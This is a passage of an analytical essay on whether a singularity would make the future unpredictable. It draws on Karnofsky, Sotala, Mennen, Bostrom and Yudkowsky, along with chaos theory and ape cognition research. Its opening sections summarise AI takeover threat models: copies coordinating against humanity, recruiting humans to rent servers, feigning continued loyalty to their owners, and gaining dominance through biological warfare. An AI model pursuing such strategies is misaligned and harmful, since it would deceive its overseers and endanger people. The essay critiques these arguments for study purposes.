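His estimate depends on how much more computing it takes to create such a system than to run it. He assumed that training takes 10^30 computing operations and that one copy needs 10^14 operations a second. Whoever trained the system could use the same amount of computing to run one copy for 10^30 ÷ 10^14 = 10^16 seconds, about 300 million years, or to run several hundred million copies for a year each. Those copies would outnumber the staff of Google or Intel more than a thousandfold and would equal 5–10% of the world's working-age population.

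Karnofsky adapted both numbers from Ajeya Cotra's report on AI timelines, adjusting them for a system that arrives fairly soon, around 2036. He assumes that running a copy takes a tenth of the computing power in Cotra's central estimate. Using her figure for running a copy but keeping his for training lowers the number of copies to about 30 million. Karnofsky says that using her central assumptions throughout would give more copies than his own estimate, presumably because training would then also need more computing power.

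He also assumed that the systems would coordinate to overthrow humanity, and left the question of why they would want to for later posts. He compared them to a huge population of highly skilled people on another planet who try to bring down civilisation using only the internet. One objection is that people could switch off the servers. Karnofsky answered that the AIs could recruit human allies to rent servers for them, or could make it look as if they were still working for the company that owned the machines. Another objection is that many companies and governments would have their own AI, so no one system could dominate. He replied that this balance of power would not help if the AIs on every side had goals different from humanity's, but the reply depends on his assumption that they would work together.

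The argument still relies partly on compounding. Several hundred million workers would be a formidable force, but people would still outnumber them. Karnofsky gets to billions by supposing that the copies earn money to rent more hardware, and do research that lets the same hardware run more copies. He accepts that this feedback loop could make the number of AIs grow explosively. Each mind stays at about human level while their number grows much as the research community does in Solomonoff's equations. But someone who rejects explosive growth can still accept the first few hundred million copies, which would be a larger staff than any organisation in history has had.

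### An edge in one skill

In *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)*, Sotala (2016) argued that a hard takeoff is sufficient but not necessary for what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world completely. He suggested that an AI might need a lead in only one skill, if that gave it a form of attack that overwhelms humanity's defences. In his example, the AI is good enough at biological warfare to defeat those defences and has moderate skills in production and logistics. It releases plagues, then builds its own infrastructure with drone factories that it bought legally.

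Sotala thought that a small edge might be enough because attack may be easier than defence. He cited the security expert Bruce Schneier's point that defenders have to succeed every time and attackers only once. But Schneier also observed that society mostly wins anyway, because attackers can't do enough damage to destroy it.

How large a lead an AI needs also depends on its goals and on who runs its infrastructure. If it runs on electricity from power stations that people operate, it would lose power by destroying those people before it could replace them. A commenter added that this protection will weaken as people automate more of their infrastructure. Sotala imagined an AI whose only goal is to calculate the digits of pi and which would accept any amount of destruction. An AI that valued the happiness of living people would need less destructive methods, which might take more sophisticated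 abilities.

In *Existential risk from AI without an intelligence explosion*, Alex Mennen (2017) thought that AI might gain a decisive advantage over humanity before an intelligence explosion began. An explosion begins when AI is sufficiently better than human researchers at creating AI, while a decisive advantage requires AI to be sufficiently better than humanity at shaping the world to its own ends. Which happens first depends on which skill is easier for machines to acquire. Mennen's reasons were that machines could not yet program AI well and might find it unusually difficult.

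That consideration has weakened since 2017. The philosopher Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* lists several minor cases in which AI has already done part of this work. It has found better algorithms for training neural networks, designed a more efficient way to multiply matrices, and helped write the code for new AI systems. Mennen's other reason is less dated. An AI might decide not to build a more intelligent successor if it couldn't make the successor share its preferences.

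Mennen acknowledged that the threat would be much weaker without an intelligence explosion. The AI would have a smaller, less decisive advantage over people, and an attempt to use it would be more likely to fail. Several AIs, perhaps many, might gain an advantage over humans without gaining one over each other. One commenter expected companies to sell human-level AI all over the world for different purposes. Another thought that an AI would need considerably superhuman abilities to defeat people who had AI to help them, and that these abilities would take a long time to develop without an explosion.

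Some arguments for this view rely on a different feedback loop instead of an intelligence explosion. *What if AI doesn't quite go FOOM?*, a LessWrong post ("FOOM" is slang for an intelligence explosion), describes a computer that gradually takes control of more of the internet and more factories. The more it controls, the faster it expands, so the first such system to reach a given size keeps pulling ahead of its rivals. The author concludes that even modest self-improvement might be enough to take over the world. But the growth rate in this story still rises with size, as it does in super-exponential growth, although it is the computer's control of resources that accelerates rather than its intelligence.

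Dai, Karnofsky, Sotala and Mennen all make claims about power. None of them argues that people would be unable to foresee what happened, and Mennen suggests that a danger without an explosion might be more predictable, because the AI's abilities would rise more slowly.

A change of power could still upset forecasts. Most forecasts of human affairs assume that people and their institutions will keep making the decisions. Karnofsky expects that if AI defeated humanity, its goals, whatever they were, would determine how the world ran. A forecaster who knew those goals might do quite well, but one who didn't would have very little to go on, even if the economy kept growing at 2% a year.

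### Faster progress on the same curve

The remaining claims are only about speed. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, set out how much good AI could do. His central prediction is that AI will compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years, which he calls the "compressed 21st century". He rejects the idea that powerful AI would transform the world instantly. *Dario Amodei on powerful AI* (2024), a blogger's early reaction to the essay, quotes the central prediction at length.

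This is roughly a tenfold speed-up in two fields, or between five and twenty times if we pair the opposite ends of his ranges. It would be an extraordinary change for patients and doctors. But Amodei evidently thinks people can still foresee a good deal about such a world, since he wrote the essay to sketch what it might be like.

Ord supposes that automated research changes the course of AI capability from A(t), the path it would follow with human researchers alone, to A(10t). Each year then brings as much progress as human researchers alone would make in a decade, but the curve keeps its shape. Capability that used to double every ten years now doubles every year, and capability that used to rise in a straight line still does, ten times as steeply. Ord warns that AI research could therefore become dangerously fast even if it never produces the explosive growth that most of his paper is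 about.

He warns that AI capabilities would improve faster than safety research, and faster than companies can deliberate or society can understand and respond. He also warns that the gap between competitors would widen. A developer three months behind the leader would lag by as much progress as humans alone would make in two and a half years. So a constant speed-up could provide the large margin that Dai thought necessary, even if the leader never got further ahead in months.

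The substitution leaves out the transition from the old speed to the new one. Ord expects AI to take over research gradually, and the growth rate would climb from its human-only level to a much higher one as this happened. Progress would be super-exponential during that period, then settle into a faster exponential once the generation time (how long each round of improvement takes) could shrink no further. A tenfold speed-up therefore needs either a sudden jump or a limited period of super-exponential growth, but not the sustained acceleration that Thorstad's version of the singularity hypothesis requires. Forecasts could become reliable again once the rate settled, but methods that used to work ten years ahead would then work only one year ahead.

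## Whether people could still predict a world with smarter minds in it

Vinge had sometimes ruled out forecasting even one year ahead. He wrote of "an opaque wall across the future", and compared people's understanding of superhuman minds to a goldfish's understanding of people. Hanson rejected this, as did several of the people he invited to comment in 1998. Most of them expected minds smarter than ours to arrive eventually, but they didn't accept that people would then be unable to foresee anything.

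### Fog instead of a wall

Hanson thought the goldfish was the wrong comparison because it assumes that minds can be ranked on a single scale of intelligence and that none can understand a mind much higher up. To him, theories of language, logic and computation suggested a sharp line between general systems, which can express a wide range of claims and eventually compute a huge range of results, and much more restricted ones. On this view, a goldfish doesn't understand people because it can't think abstractly at all, while people can and so are general systems, as any smarter mind would be. Hanson added that even some very stupid computer programs could handle almost anything people explained to them in enough detail.

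Hanson conceded that the best account of the most capable new minds might need concepts that nobody had developed yet. But he saw little reason to think that people couldn't develop those concepts or learn them from someone else. Researchers had learned a great deal about quantum computers after only a few years of serious thought. Groups of people also manage systems too complex for any one member to understand. Hanson expected new kinds of mind to make the future somewhat harder to predict, but he saw no sharp limit to how far ahead people could see, only a view that "fades into a fog of possibilities, as usual".

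Damien Sullivan, another commenter, made a similar argument from the theory of computation. People can act as universal Turing machines, idealised computers that can run any program given enough time and memory. The difference between a superhuman mind and ours would therefore be like that between a new computer and an old one with less memory, rather than that between a computer and a wristwatch. Sullivan allowed that some ideas might have more parts than a human could hold in memory.

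That allowance weakens the argument a good deal, because forecasts have deadlines. *Limits of the Technological Singularity* (2020), a conference paper, describes an experiment in which a chess program took about four hours to examine 2^34 positions, or 17 billion. A person who followed the same instructions at one position a second would choose the same move after about 540 years. The person could understand everything in the program and still be unable to predict its move in time.

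Hanson's argument is also more about understanding ideas than predicting them. People came to understand quantum computers after someone had thought of them, but an idea that is easy to explain may still be unexpected. A reader of Yudkowsky's LessWrong post *Expected creative surprises* raised this objection to Hanson in terms of probability. A superhuman mind might use concepts that people can't conceive of and so have given no probability. Surprise is usually measured as −log p, which makes an event with zero probability infinitely surprising. A forecaster could avoid infinite surprise by reserving, say, 5% for "something I haven't thought of", but she still couldn't say what it would be.

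### What would count as a prediction

Michael Nielsen, a quantum physicist, argued that predicting usually means assigning different probabilities to different possible futures, rather than being certain of one. Before the 1996 American presidential election, for example, nobody could be sure that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but the available information justified giving him a very high probability of winning. By this standard, a future is wholly "unknowable" only if people have no grounds for thinking any outcome more likely than another, and Nielsen thought it ridiculous to claim this about a world with dominant AI.

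He expected science to exclude many possibilities. According to special relativity, anyone who could send signals faster than light could also communicate backwards in time, which is a good reason to think that no machine will do it. In 1982 two groups showed that quantum mechanics forbids a device that copies unknown quantum states. They used only facts that physicists had known since the 1920s, so existing theories may imply further limits that nobody has noticed. Computer scientists have also proved that no classical or quantum computer can efficiently solve a problem called Succinct Circuit Value. A machine could solve it in principle, but even modest cases would need impossible amounts of time and memory.

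None of this refutes Unpredictability as Bostrom defined it, since his definition exempts whatever follows directly from physics. Nielsen admitted that such limits were "arguably not so interesting". The forecasts that a singularity is supposed to make impossible are about how social, political and economic institutions would develop. Nielsen wasn't sure that anyone could say much about that, and pointed out that it is already hard today.

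Hal Finney, a programmer who took part in the mailing-list debate about Vinge's idea, thought that even insects predict people to some extent. A butterfly's instincts treat a person as a large animal to avoid, which often works, and fleas, lice and cockroaches have thrived around humans. Insects track only a few features of the world, but within those limits they model human behaviour fairly well. Finney concluded that people might likewise foresee some simple aspects of what superhuman minds did, without coming close to understanding them. Such limited foresight could still miss serious dangers, just as a cockroach that runs from footsteps cannot anticipate poisoned bait.

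### Predicting from values

Bostrom regretted that some writers had made Unpredictability, the claim that we don't know and can't find out what the world would be like after a singularity, part of the definition of a singularity. People who believed this claim would have no reason to try to make the singularity go well, because they couldn't anticipate the effects of their actions. That is a good reason to hope the claim is false, but it isn't evidence against it.

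He supported this with predictions he thought people could already make. A superintelligence would probably colonise space in every direction at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. If several independent agents competed, people could use economic reasoning to predict some of their behaviour. The most detailed predictions would come from knowing what a superintelligence values. People will build the first one, so they can influence its values. It will have the technology to reshape the world to fit those values, and no reason to abandon the most basic ones. We therefore need to work out what its builders will value in order to predict the result.

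In what Bostrom called the track hypothesis, each thing the builders might plausibly value defines an end state that contains as much of it as possible. Once events are on a track toward one of these end states, they continue until they reach it.

He acknowledged that people might know a superintelligence wanted to maximise pleasure without being able to compute what arrangement of matter would do so, or to imagine what living in that world would be like. He also assumed that the builders would make no serious mistake. If they meant to give the machine one value and accidentally gave it another, a forecaster who relied on their intentions would confidently predict the wrong world. Even a correct forecast of the end state could leave out most of what people want to know, such as what would happen to employment or elections ten years into the transition.

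### A surge

The philosopher Max More expected the existing world to slow superintelligence down. A very fast mind would still have to wait for the results of experiments, and it would need money and the cooperation of slower people, companies and machines. He noted that businesses had used computers for decades before productivity appeared to rise, because they first had to reorganise their work. He expected "a Surge, not a Singularity", with faster progress but no sudden break. If he was right, forecasts about cities, laws and wages might remain useful even when new ideas came from minds that nobody could understand.

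Finney worried that new ideas might come out of laboratories far faster than society could absorb them. He called the resulting strain between people who pushed ahead and people who held back "social shear". Hanson answered that there had always been many more ideas than people could put into practice.

More accepted that the pace would depend on how many superintelligences there were and how far they surpassed people. He thought a single one would change little, but millions of fast minds working together would bring rapid improvements. Karnofsky's several hundred million copies would far exceed that number. More also made an exception for the case where advanced robotics and nanotechnology arrived first, since machines could then do physical work without waiting for people.

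Slow institutions give forecasters more time, because an invention takes years to spread and forecasters can watch it happen. But this doesn't help them guess the next invention. More's argument applies to the fear that events will move too fast, but leaves open whether people could foresee what smarter minds would think of.

### Moves and outcomes

In 1998, Yudkowsky took a harder line than Vinge. His answer to what life would be like after the singularity was "Mu", a Zen reply that rejects the question. His later work is more careful and gives the best account of what people could and couldn't predict.

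Anyone who could always predict the next move of the chess computer Deep Blue could play just as well by making that move. *Vinge's Principle*, an article on the website Arbital, points out that anyone who writes a program that plays better than people therefore gives up the ability to predict its exact moves without a machine's help. Yampolskiy (2019) goes further in *Unpredictability of AI* and presents unpredictability as a formal impossibility result. But the chess argument rules out only perfect prediction, since a spectator could guess half of a champion's moves correctly without being able to play as well as the champion.

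The programmers also knew that Deep Blue would try to win. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* is named for the way people become less sure of a player's next move, but more sure of the result, as the player gets stronger. The article explicitly rejects the idea that we can know nothing about minds smarter than our own.

It illustrates the difference with an imaginary chess opponent called RandomBlue. On each turn, you assign a probability to each move Deep Blue might make, and RandomBlue picks its move at random according to those probabilities. Your predictions for any single turn are the same for both players, but you expect Deep Blue to beat you and RandomBlue to lose.

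To predict the result of a chess game, people need to know what a player is trying to achieve and how good it is, as well as which moves it is likely to make. When Deep Blue makes a move that you thought unlikely, you conclude that it has found something you missed and that your position is worse than you believed. When RandomBlue makes the same move, you conclude that it has blundered by chance and that you will win sooner. A person with unlimited computing power wouldn't need separate knowledge of the player's goal and skill, because she could work out every possible continuation and derive her beliefs about the result from her beliefs about single moves.

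Something similar happened with AlphaGo, the program that beat leading professionals at the board game Go. In material published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, Yudkowsky recalls that professionals thought AlphaGo was making mistakes. They knew its only goal was to win, but they expected a strong player to build up a visible lead in territory early in the game, which turned out not to be the best way to win.

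People can predict a superior player's moves only where there is little room to play better than people do. In a simple, closed game such as noughts and crosses, we already know the best play, and no intelligence can improve on it. In more complicated settings, a mind may be hard to predict even if it is no smarter than we are. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* describes an AI that is less competent than people overall but searches among options that people find difficult to consider. Unusual minds could therefore make forecasts wrong even before machines gained a lead over humans.

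### When goals are unknown or minds compete

Prediction would be harder in the world at large than chess makes it look. In *Belief in Intelligence*, an essay on Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky imagines that a friend is driving him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He can't predict the friend's turns, but he is confident that they will arrive because he knows that the friend wants him to catch the flight, can plan a route and knows the city well enough. If he didn't know where the friend wanted to go, he couldn't predict the destination either.

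He also admits that the outcomes people can foresee are extremely vague. "Kasparov wins" covers a vast number of final positions, but it is a useful prediction because chess has only three possible results. The world has no such short list of results, so knowing that a superintelligence will get what it wants doesn't let people predict the price of housing or the fate of a government, unless what it wants depends on them.

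People might still learn something about a mind without knowing its goals. If we found a huge alien machine with metal pipes and superconducting cables, we could infer that intelligent beings had built it to move materials and energy efficiently, even if we didn't know what the energy was for. *Vingean uncertainty* concludes that we may be surer of an agent's methods than of its goals, because so many goals require the same methods. Bostrom's prediction about colonising space uses similar reasoning, since more matter and energy help with almost any purpose. We could also guess that an agent wanted the results it had produced before, and expect more of the same.

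Competition can also make outcomes hard to predict. A spectator who knows little about chess can predict that Kasparov will beat an ordinary grandmaster. If Kasparov plays someone of equal strength, she can't predict even the winner, although both players' goals are clear. She can expect only a well-played game. Yudkowsky compares AlphaGo to a busy stock market, where prices sometimes make large moves whose direction an ordinary person can't predict. Traders exploit any pattern they find, so the remaining patterns are ones that nobody can easily use.

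Economic theory predicts some results of such competition. For example, two markets that trade the same share will keep its price nearly equal, because traders profit from any gap. This supports Bostrom's claim that rivalry makes some behaviour predictable, but the theory can't predict which firm, country or machine will prevail. In his 1998 contribution, Yudkowsky questioned the premise of competition itself. He asked whether superhuman agents would have conflicting goals or limited resources, and whether there would be more than one agent that people could tell apart. If not, economic reasoning could predict little about them.

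A world with smarter minds in it would be most predictable if a single agent had no serious rival and people knew its goals. Other arrangements may be much better for people but harder to forecast.

### Whether chaos limits smarter minds too

Some things may be impossible for any mind to predict. In a chaotic system, tiny differences at the start grow until two almost identical beginnings lead to unrelated results, even though the system follows fixed laws. If an error grows by a factor g at each step, an initial error ε reaches a size Δ after

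T = log(Δ/ε) / log g

steps. Better measurements make ε smaller, but T rises only with the logarithm of the improvement.

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, uses pinball to illustrate the limits of prediction in *You can't predict a game of pinball*. Each time the ball hits a bumper, the uncertainty about its position grows about fivefold. An initial error as wide as an atom, 10^−10 metres, grows to 2.4 centimetres after twelve bounces, roughly the width of the ball. Making the initial error a million times smaller would extend the prediction by only eight or nine bounces. AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* argues that Heisenberg's uncertainty principle guarantees some error at the atomic scale, so even an arbitrarily intelligent mind could predict only a limited number of bounces.

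*Limits of the Technological Singularity* makes the same argument with a simple equation:

x_t = (x_{t−1})² − 1.9

With an initial error of 10^−10 metres in an object's position, predictions stayed within 50% of the true value for 49 seconds. When the error was a million times smaller, they lasted 74 seconds, or about four more seconds for each tenfold improvement. Even measuring to the Planck length, which the paper treats as the smallest measurable distance, would only about triple the original 49 seconds. For three bodies moving under one another's gravity, a similar improvement extended the prediction time from 1,865 seconds to 10,394.

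The paper concludes that superintelligent machines might be only marginally better than people at prediction and planning. In its supporting chess experiment, the program Stockfish searched 100 middle-game positions to increasing depths. Beyond about half a million board positions, doubling the search changed the chosen move only about 5% of the time. But the experiment judged moves by Stockfish's own deepest search, so it couldn't detect good moves that Stockfish misjudges at every depth. The same paper reports that AlphaZero, a program that uses neural networks, beat Stockfish decisively in a 1,000-game match through better judgement, even though deeper search had brought Stockfish little benefit.

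A mind can also succeed without long forecasts. A comment on *You can't predict a game of pinball* argues that the better you can control events, the less you need to predict them. A good pinball player doesn't know where the ball will be after twelve bounces, but keeps it in play by watching it and using the flippers. Likewise, a strong chess player's win is predictable because the player responds to whatever happens and keeps steering towards the same result.

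Forecasters may not need the details either. AI Impacts notes that the statistics of chaotic motion often remain predictable. For example, we can expect July in London to be warmer than January without knowing the weather on any particular day. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* accepts that nobody can forecast the weather more than about two weeks ahead, but argues that a superintelligence could outsmart people despite such limits. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* also accepts that the limits are real, but expects that AI could improve substantially on human thinking. Even *Limits of the Technological Singularity* warns that a machine that predicted stock prices five seconds earlier than its rivals could dominate trading.

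Chaos leaves people and smarter minds equally unable to predict some things, such as the exact weather a month from now, but it doesn't help people work out what a smarter mind will decide. People can't predict Deep Blue's next move even though chess involves no measurement error, since both players see every piece.

In *The Singularity is Nonsense*, Tim Tyler uses chaos to argue that prediction never breaks down at a particular date. Some things are unpredictable after a few seconds and others are predictable for billions of years, and he thinks this will always be so. His argument holds for chaos, which has always existed, but a new kind of mind that began making decisions in business, science and politics could weaken forecasts in all three at about the same time.

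### Speed and opacity

In the debate over Vinge's claims, Yudkowsky separated the question of speed from the question of whether better minds are unknowable. He observed that people can estimate speed from graphs, while unknowability is either a philosophical matter or a fact about how minds work. A growth curve is therefore direct evidence only about speed.

Suppose each doubling of technology brings roughly as much novelty as the last, so forecasters can predict three doublings ahead but no further. How many years ahead they can predict then depends on how long those doublings take.

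| Pattern of growth | Horizon at the start | After one more doubling | After two more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every doubling takes 2 years | 6 years | 6 years | 6 years |
| The same, after one tenfold speed-up | 0.6 years | 0.6 years | 0.6 years |
| Doublings take 2 years, 1 year, 6 months and so on | 3.5 years | 1.75 years | 0.875 years |

With steady exponential growth, the horizon never gets shorter. A single speed-up shortens it once. It keeps shrinking only in the last row, where it is about 30 hours after ten doublings. The horizon can shrink towards zero only if the growth rate rises without limit, which is super-exponential growth.

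Planning may fail long before the prediction horizon reaches zero. A parliament that needs two years to pass a law can plan with a six-year horizon but not with a seven-month one. A single tenfold speed-up would be enough to shorten the horizon that much, with no further acceleration.

The table also assumes that the forecasters don't change. If they began to think ten times faster, a horizon of 0.6 years would give them as much thinking time as six years had before. Michael Lorrey argued in the 1998 debate that a singularity would never arrive, because people who improved along with their technology would always see it ahead of them. Vinge agreed that someone who became superhuman might experience a horizon rather than a break. He kept the word "singularity" because he expected the change to be as large as the difference between a chimpanzee and a human, and doubted that whoever came through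 it would still be the same person. Lorrey's argument also doesn't apply to people who stay as they are.

People would find a smarter mind hard to predict at any rate of growth. If a chess program played better than any human and nobody ever improved it, its next move would be just as hard to guess ten years later. Vinge had met the same difficulty as a young writer, when he tried to write a story about the first human with amplified intelligence. Although the story involved only one smarter mind and no continuing growth in intelligence, the editor John Campbell rejected it with the words "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

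However, a novelist has to write the character's actual thoughts, while a forecaster may need to predict only their result. Hanson and the other critics were therefore right to reject the idea of a point beyond which people could know nothing. But they did not show that forecasts would remain as good as before, and their objections do not refute Vinge's milder claim that progress would become less understandable.

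Slow growth would postpone the problem, though. Hanson wrote in one of his messages that Vinge differed from most people on timing, because they could accept such changes over a billion years and Vinge expected them within a few. Yudkowsky similarly asked Hanson whether, speed aside, he would agree that the world in a million or a billion years would be unknowable to us. Anyone who answers yes accepts that the future could be unknowable without super-exponential growth. But growth must be super-exponential for the forecasting horizon to keep shrinking however often forecasters adjust to the new pace.

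## What separates humans from other apes and from Neanderthals

Vinge measured a singularity against the difference between a chimpanzee and a human. That difference looks small by some of the measures biologists and archaeologists have used, and enormous by others.

### Brains and numbers

Humans and chimpanzees shared a common ancestor about six million years ago. A human brain has a volume of about 1,350 cubic centimetres, and a chimpanzee's about 400. *Can a few non‐coding mutations make a human brain?* gives about 86 billion neurons for humans and an estimated 28 billion for chimpanzees. The human figure comes from neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel's group, which dissolves brain tissue into a soup of cell nuclei, counts the nuclei in a small sample and scales up.

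| | Humans | Chimpanzees | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain volume | about 1,350 cm³ | about 400 cm³ | 3.4 |
| Neurons | 86 billion | 28 billion (estimate) | 3.1 |
| Present population | about 8.3 billion | about 170,000 to 300,000 | 28,000 to 49,000 |

The human brain stands out among primates only for its total number of neurons. According to *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution*, its mass, the volume of its cortex and the share of its neurons in the cortex are what one would expect of a primate with that many neurons.

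Across mammals, even the total number of neurons is a poor guide to intelligence. Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014), in *The elephant brain in numbers*, counted 257 billion neurons in the brain of an African elephant, three times the human number. But 97.5% of them were in the cerebellum, which helps control movement. The elephant's cerebral cortex has only about 5.6 billion, while a human's has about 16 billion. The proportions of the human cortex may also matter. *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers* reports that the prefrontal cortex, which is important for planning, makes up nearly 30% of the human neocortex and 17% of a chimpanzee's.

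Cortical neuron counts also vary widely among people. *The uniqueness of the human brain* compares three studies, and in each the person with the most neurons had at least twice as many as the person with the fewest. Doubling the count evidently doesn't produce a new kind of mind, so it isn't clear how much of the gap between species a threefold difference explains.

### The same tests for children and apes

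A more direct approach is to give humans and apes the same problems. In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) tested 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees in African sanctuaries and 32 orangutans in Indonesia. Ten of the sixteen tasks involved the physical world, such as finding hidden rewards, comparing quantities and using tools. The other six were social, such as following someone's gaze or working out what a person was trying to do.

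The researchers wanted to choose between two explanations of human ability. If people have more general intelligence, children should beat apes by a similar margin on both kinds of task. If people instead evolved special skills for learning from one another, young children should lead only on the social tasks.

| Correct responses | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
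| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| Following a reward as it changes place | 57% | 70% | 47% |
| Finding a reward from the noise it makes | 85% | 61% | 56% |
| Copying a demonstrated solution | 86% | 10% | 7% |

The averages fit the second explanation. Children and chimpanzees did equally well on the physical tasks, while the children did about twice as well on the social ones. The largest difference was in copying a solution that someone had just demonstrated.

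However, the children also did better on the three physical tasks in which they had to work out a cause before acting. Herrmann and colleagues therefore allowed that the distinctive human skill might be understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts. Humans also designed the tests and gave all the demonstrations, which may have put the apes at a disadvantage. Earlier studies with the same social tasks, though, had found no significant effect when apes watched other apes.

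The results are limited evidence about adults, because the chimpanzees were ten years old on average and the children were toddlers who had been talking for about a year. Equal scores on the physical tasks show that the human lead there is small before schooling, but it could grow later. Brain size alone did not determine the scores, since *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports similar performance in a bird.

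### A chimpanzee's memory for numbers

On at least one test, a young chimpanzee beat adult humans. Inoue and Matsuzawa (2007), in *Working memory of numerals in chimpanzees*, taught six chimpanzees, three mothers and their offspring, to touch the numerals 1 to 9 on a screen in ascending order. In the hardest version of the test, five numerals appeared in random places for as little as 210 milliseconds, which is too short to move one's eyes around the screen. White squares then covered the numerals, and the chimpanzee had to touch the squares in the right order from memory. Guessing would succeed once in 120 attempts.

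Inoue and Matsuzawa compared nine university students with Ayumu, the best of the young chimpanzees, and his mother Ai. Society for Science's *Primate memory showdown* reports that when the numerals stayed visible for 650 milliseconds, Ayumu and the students both succeeded about 80% of the time. At 210 milliseconds, the students fell to about 40%, while Ayumu stayed near 80%. Ai did worse than the average student.

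But Ayumu had practised for many sessions, and the students had not practised at all. Silberberg and Kearns (2009), in *Memory for the order of briefly presented numerals in humans*, trained two people on the task, and their accuracy rose to match his. Two people are a very small sample, but enough to show that humans can do it. Ayumu's result is therefore not good evidence that chimpanzees have better memories than people. It does show that a chimpanzee can equal a practised adult human at a demanding mental task, so the human advantage over chimpanzees varies from task to task.

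### Cumulative culture

Adult humans learn most of what they can do from other people. Cumulative culture is knowledge and technique that each generation inherits and adds to, until the result is beyond what one person could invent. Anthropologists often compare it to a ratchet because a population keeps each improvement and builds on it. A bow and arrow, for example, combines several inventions that a person starting from nothing would be unlikely to make in one lifetime.

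Dean, Kendal and colleagues (2012), in *Identification of the Social and Cognitive Processes Underlying Human Cumulative Culture*, tried to observe the cultural ratchet on a small scale. They built a puzzle box with three stages that had to be solved in order, with a better reward at each stage. Sliding a door released the first reward, pressing a button let the door slide further, and turning a dial let it slide further still. They gave versions of the box to groups of capuchin monkeys, chimpanzees, and children aged three and four.

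After 30 hours with the box, one of 33 chimpanzees had reached the third stage and four more the second. After 53 hours, two capuchins had reached the second stage and none had reached the third. The children had only two and a half hours, but 15 of the 35 reached the third stage. Adding trained chimpanzees as demonstrators to four further groups did little to help the others.

The researchers also saw children at the box teach one another 23 times, always with words such as "push that button there", and give away rewards 215 times, but saw no chimpanzee or capuchin do either. All 15 children who reached the third stage had received lessons or gifts, or had mostly copied what others did. None of the 11 children without such support got past the second stage.

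Dean and colleagues concluded that teaching, imitation and generosity made cumulative culture possible. Reindl, Gwilliams and colleagues (2020), in *Skills and motivations underlying children's cumulative cultural learning*, tested this by giving the same box to 35 children, who each worked alone for up to 20 minutes. Some reached the third stage. So the box doesn't require knowledge that a child could get only from others, and the children in the original groups may have succeeded partly for reasons other than those three.

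Reindl and colleagues traced much of the disagreement to two definitions. Under the first, culture is cumulative whenever a population improves a technique step by step. Japanese macaques meet this definition because they have improved how they wash sweet potatoes over several decades. The second also requires that no individual could have invented the result alone, and the evidence for that outside our species has been much weaker.

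Some primatologists think that chimpanzees meet the stricter definition too. *Collective knowledge and the dynamics of culture in chimpanzees* presents Christophe Boesch's argument that the animals' techniques for cracking nuts, extracting honey and catching termites differ from place to place in ways that suggest steps were added over time. But nobody saw those steps being added. National Geographic's *Why humans stand on giant shoulders, but chimps and monkeys don't* quotes the researcher Victoria Horner, who accepted that humans are much better at cumulative culture but didn't think the puzzle box showed that chimpanzees lack it entirely.

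One possible obstacle is that chimpanzees are slow to give up a method that works. *Foundations of cumulative culture in apes* reports an experiment in which chimpanzees learned a laborious way to get a reward and then saw a better one. Only a small minority switched, but most of those that saw the alternative did so when the researchers made the old method much less efficient. Davis, Rawlings and colleagues (2022), in *Cognitive flexibility supports the development of cumulative cultural learning in children*, found that most children aged three to five switched to the better method after seeing it. Dean and colleagues, however, had found no sign that reluctance to switch held their chimpanzees back, so this reluctance probably depends on how well the animals already know the old method.

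### Learning what one cannot invent

Two experiments published on the same day in March 2024 tested whether animals can learn from others what they fail to invent alone. *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate* (van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues, 2024) reports on 66 chimpanzees in two groups at a sanctuary in Zambia. To get peanuts from a machine, a chimpanzee had to fetch a wooden ball, pull out a drawer, hold it open, put the ball in and push the drawer shut. The researchers left the machine and about 75 balls with each group for three months. None of the chimpanzees worked out the sequence, although each group once broke off the lid and took the peanuts.

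The researchers then trained one female in each group. Over 39 two-hour sessions, 14 of the other 64 chimpanzees learned to use the machine. Each had watched at least nine successful attempts at close range before succeeding, and the order in which they learned matched who had watched whom. But most never learned, including one female, Renate, who saw 406 demonstrations. Most of the videos from the first three months were lost in a theft, so the claim that the chimpanzees tried hard during that period rests partly on the researchers' memory.

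Bridges, Royka and colleagues (2024), in *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone*, found something similar in bumblebees. To open a box, a bee had to push a blue tab aside, for no reward, and then push a red tab to uncover sugar solution. No bee opened a box in the three colonies without a trained bee, although two colonies had access for three hours a day over 12 days and the third over 24. When the researchers paired untrained bees with trained demonstrators, 5 of 15 learned to open the box, though only two did so often enough to count as proficient.

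These results undermine the idea that only humans can learn from others what they cannot discover by themselves. But in both experiments, people designed the solution and taught it to the first animal. The researchers could train bees to push the blue tab only by temporarily rewarding that step. To build up anything like human technology, a population would have to repeatedly invent such solutions as well as learn them.

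Thomas Morgan and Marcus Feldman accept in a later review, *Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative* (2024), that animal traditions can accumulate. But they argue that these traditions soon stop developing, whereas people can keep combining and extending what they know without any evident limit. Their view that humans differ in how far accumulation can go seems to fit the experiments better than the older claim that accumulation itself is uniquely human.

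### Why the size of a population matters

If technique depends on learning from others, it should also depend on how many others there are. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich gave this idea a mathematical form in *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004). Suppose that in each generation, all N members of a population try to copy the most skilled person. The typical learner falls short of that person by an amount α. Learners also vary, by an amount β, and a few do better than their model through luck or insight. The next generation copies the best of them. On average, the highest level of skill changes in each generation by

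−α + β(ln N + 0.577)

The first term is the skill the population loses through poor copying, and the second is the skill it gains from having many learners, one of whom may surpass the person they copy. Skill improves only if N is greater than e^(α/β − 0.577).

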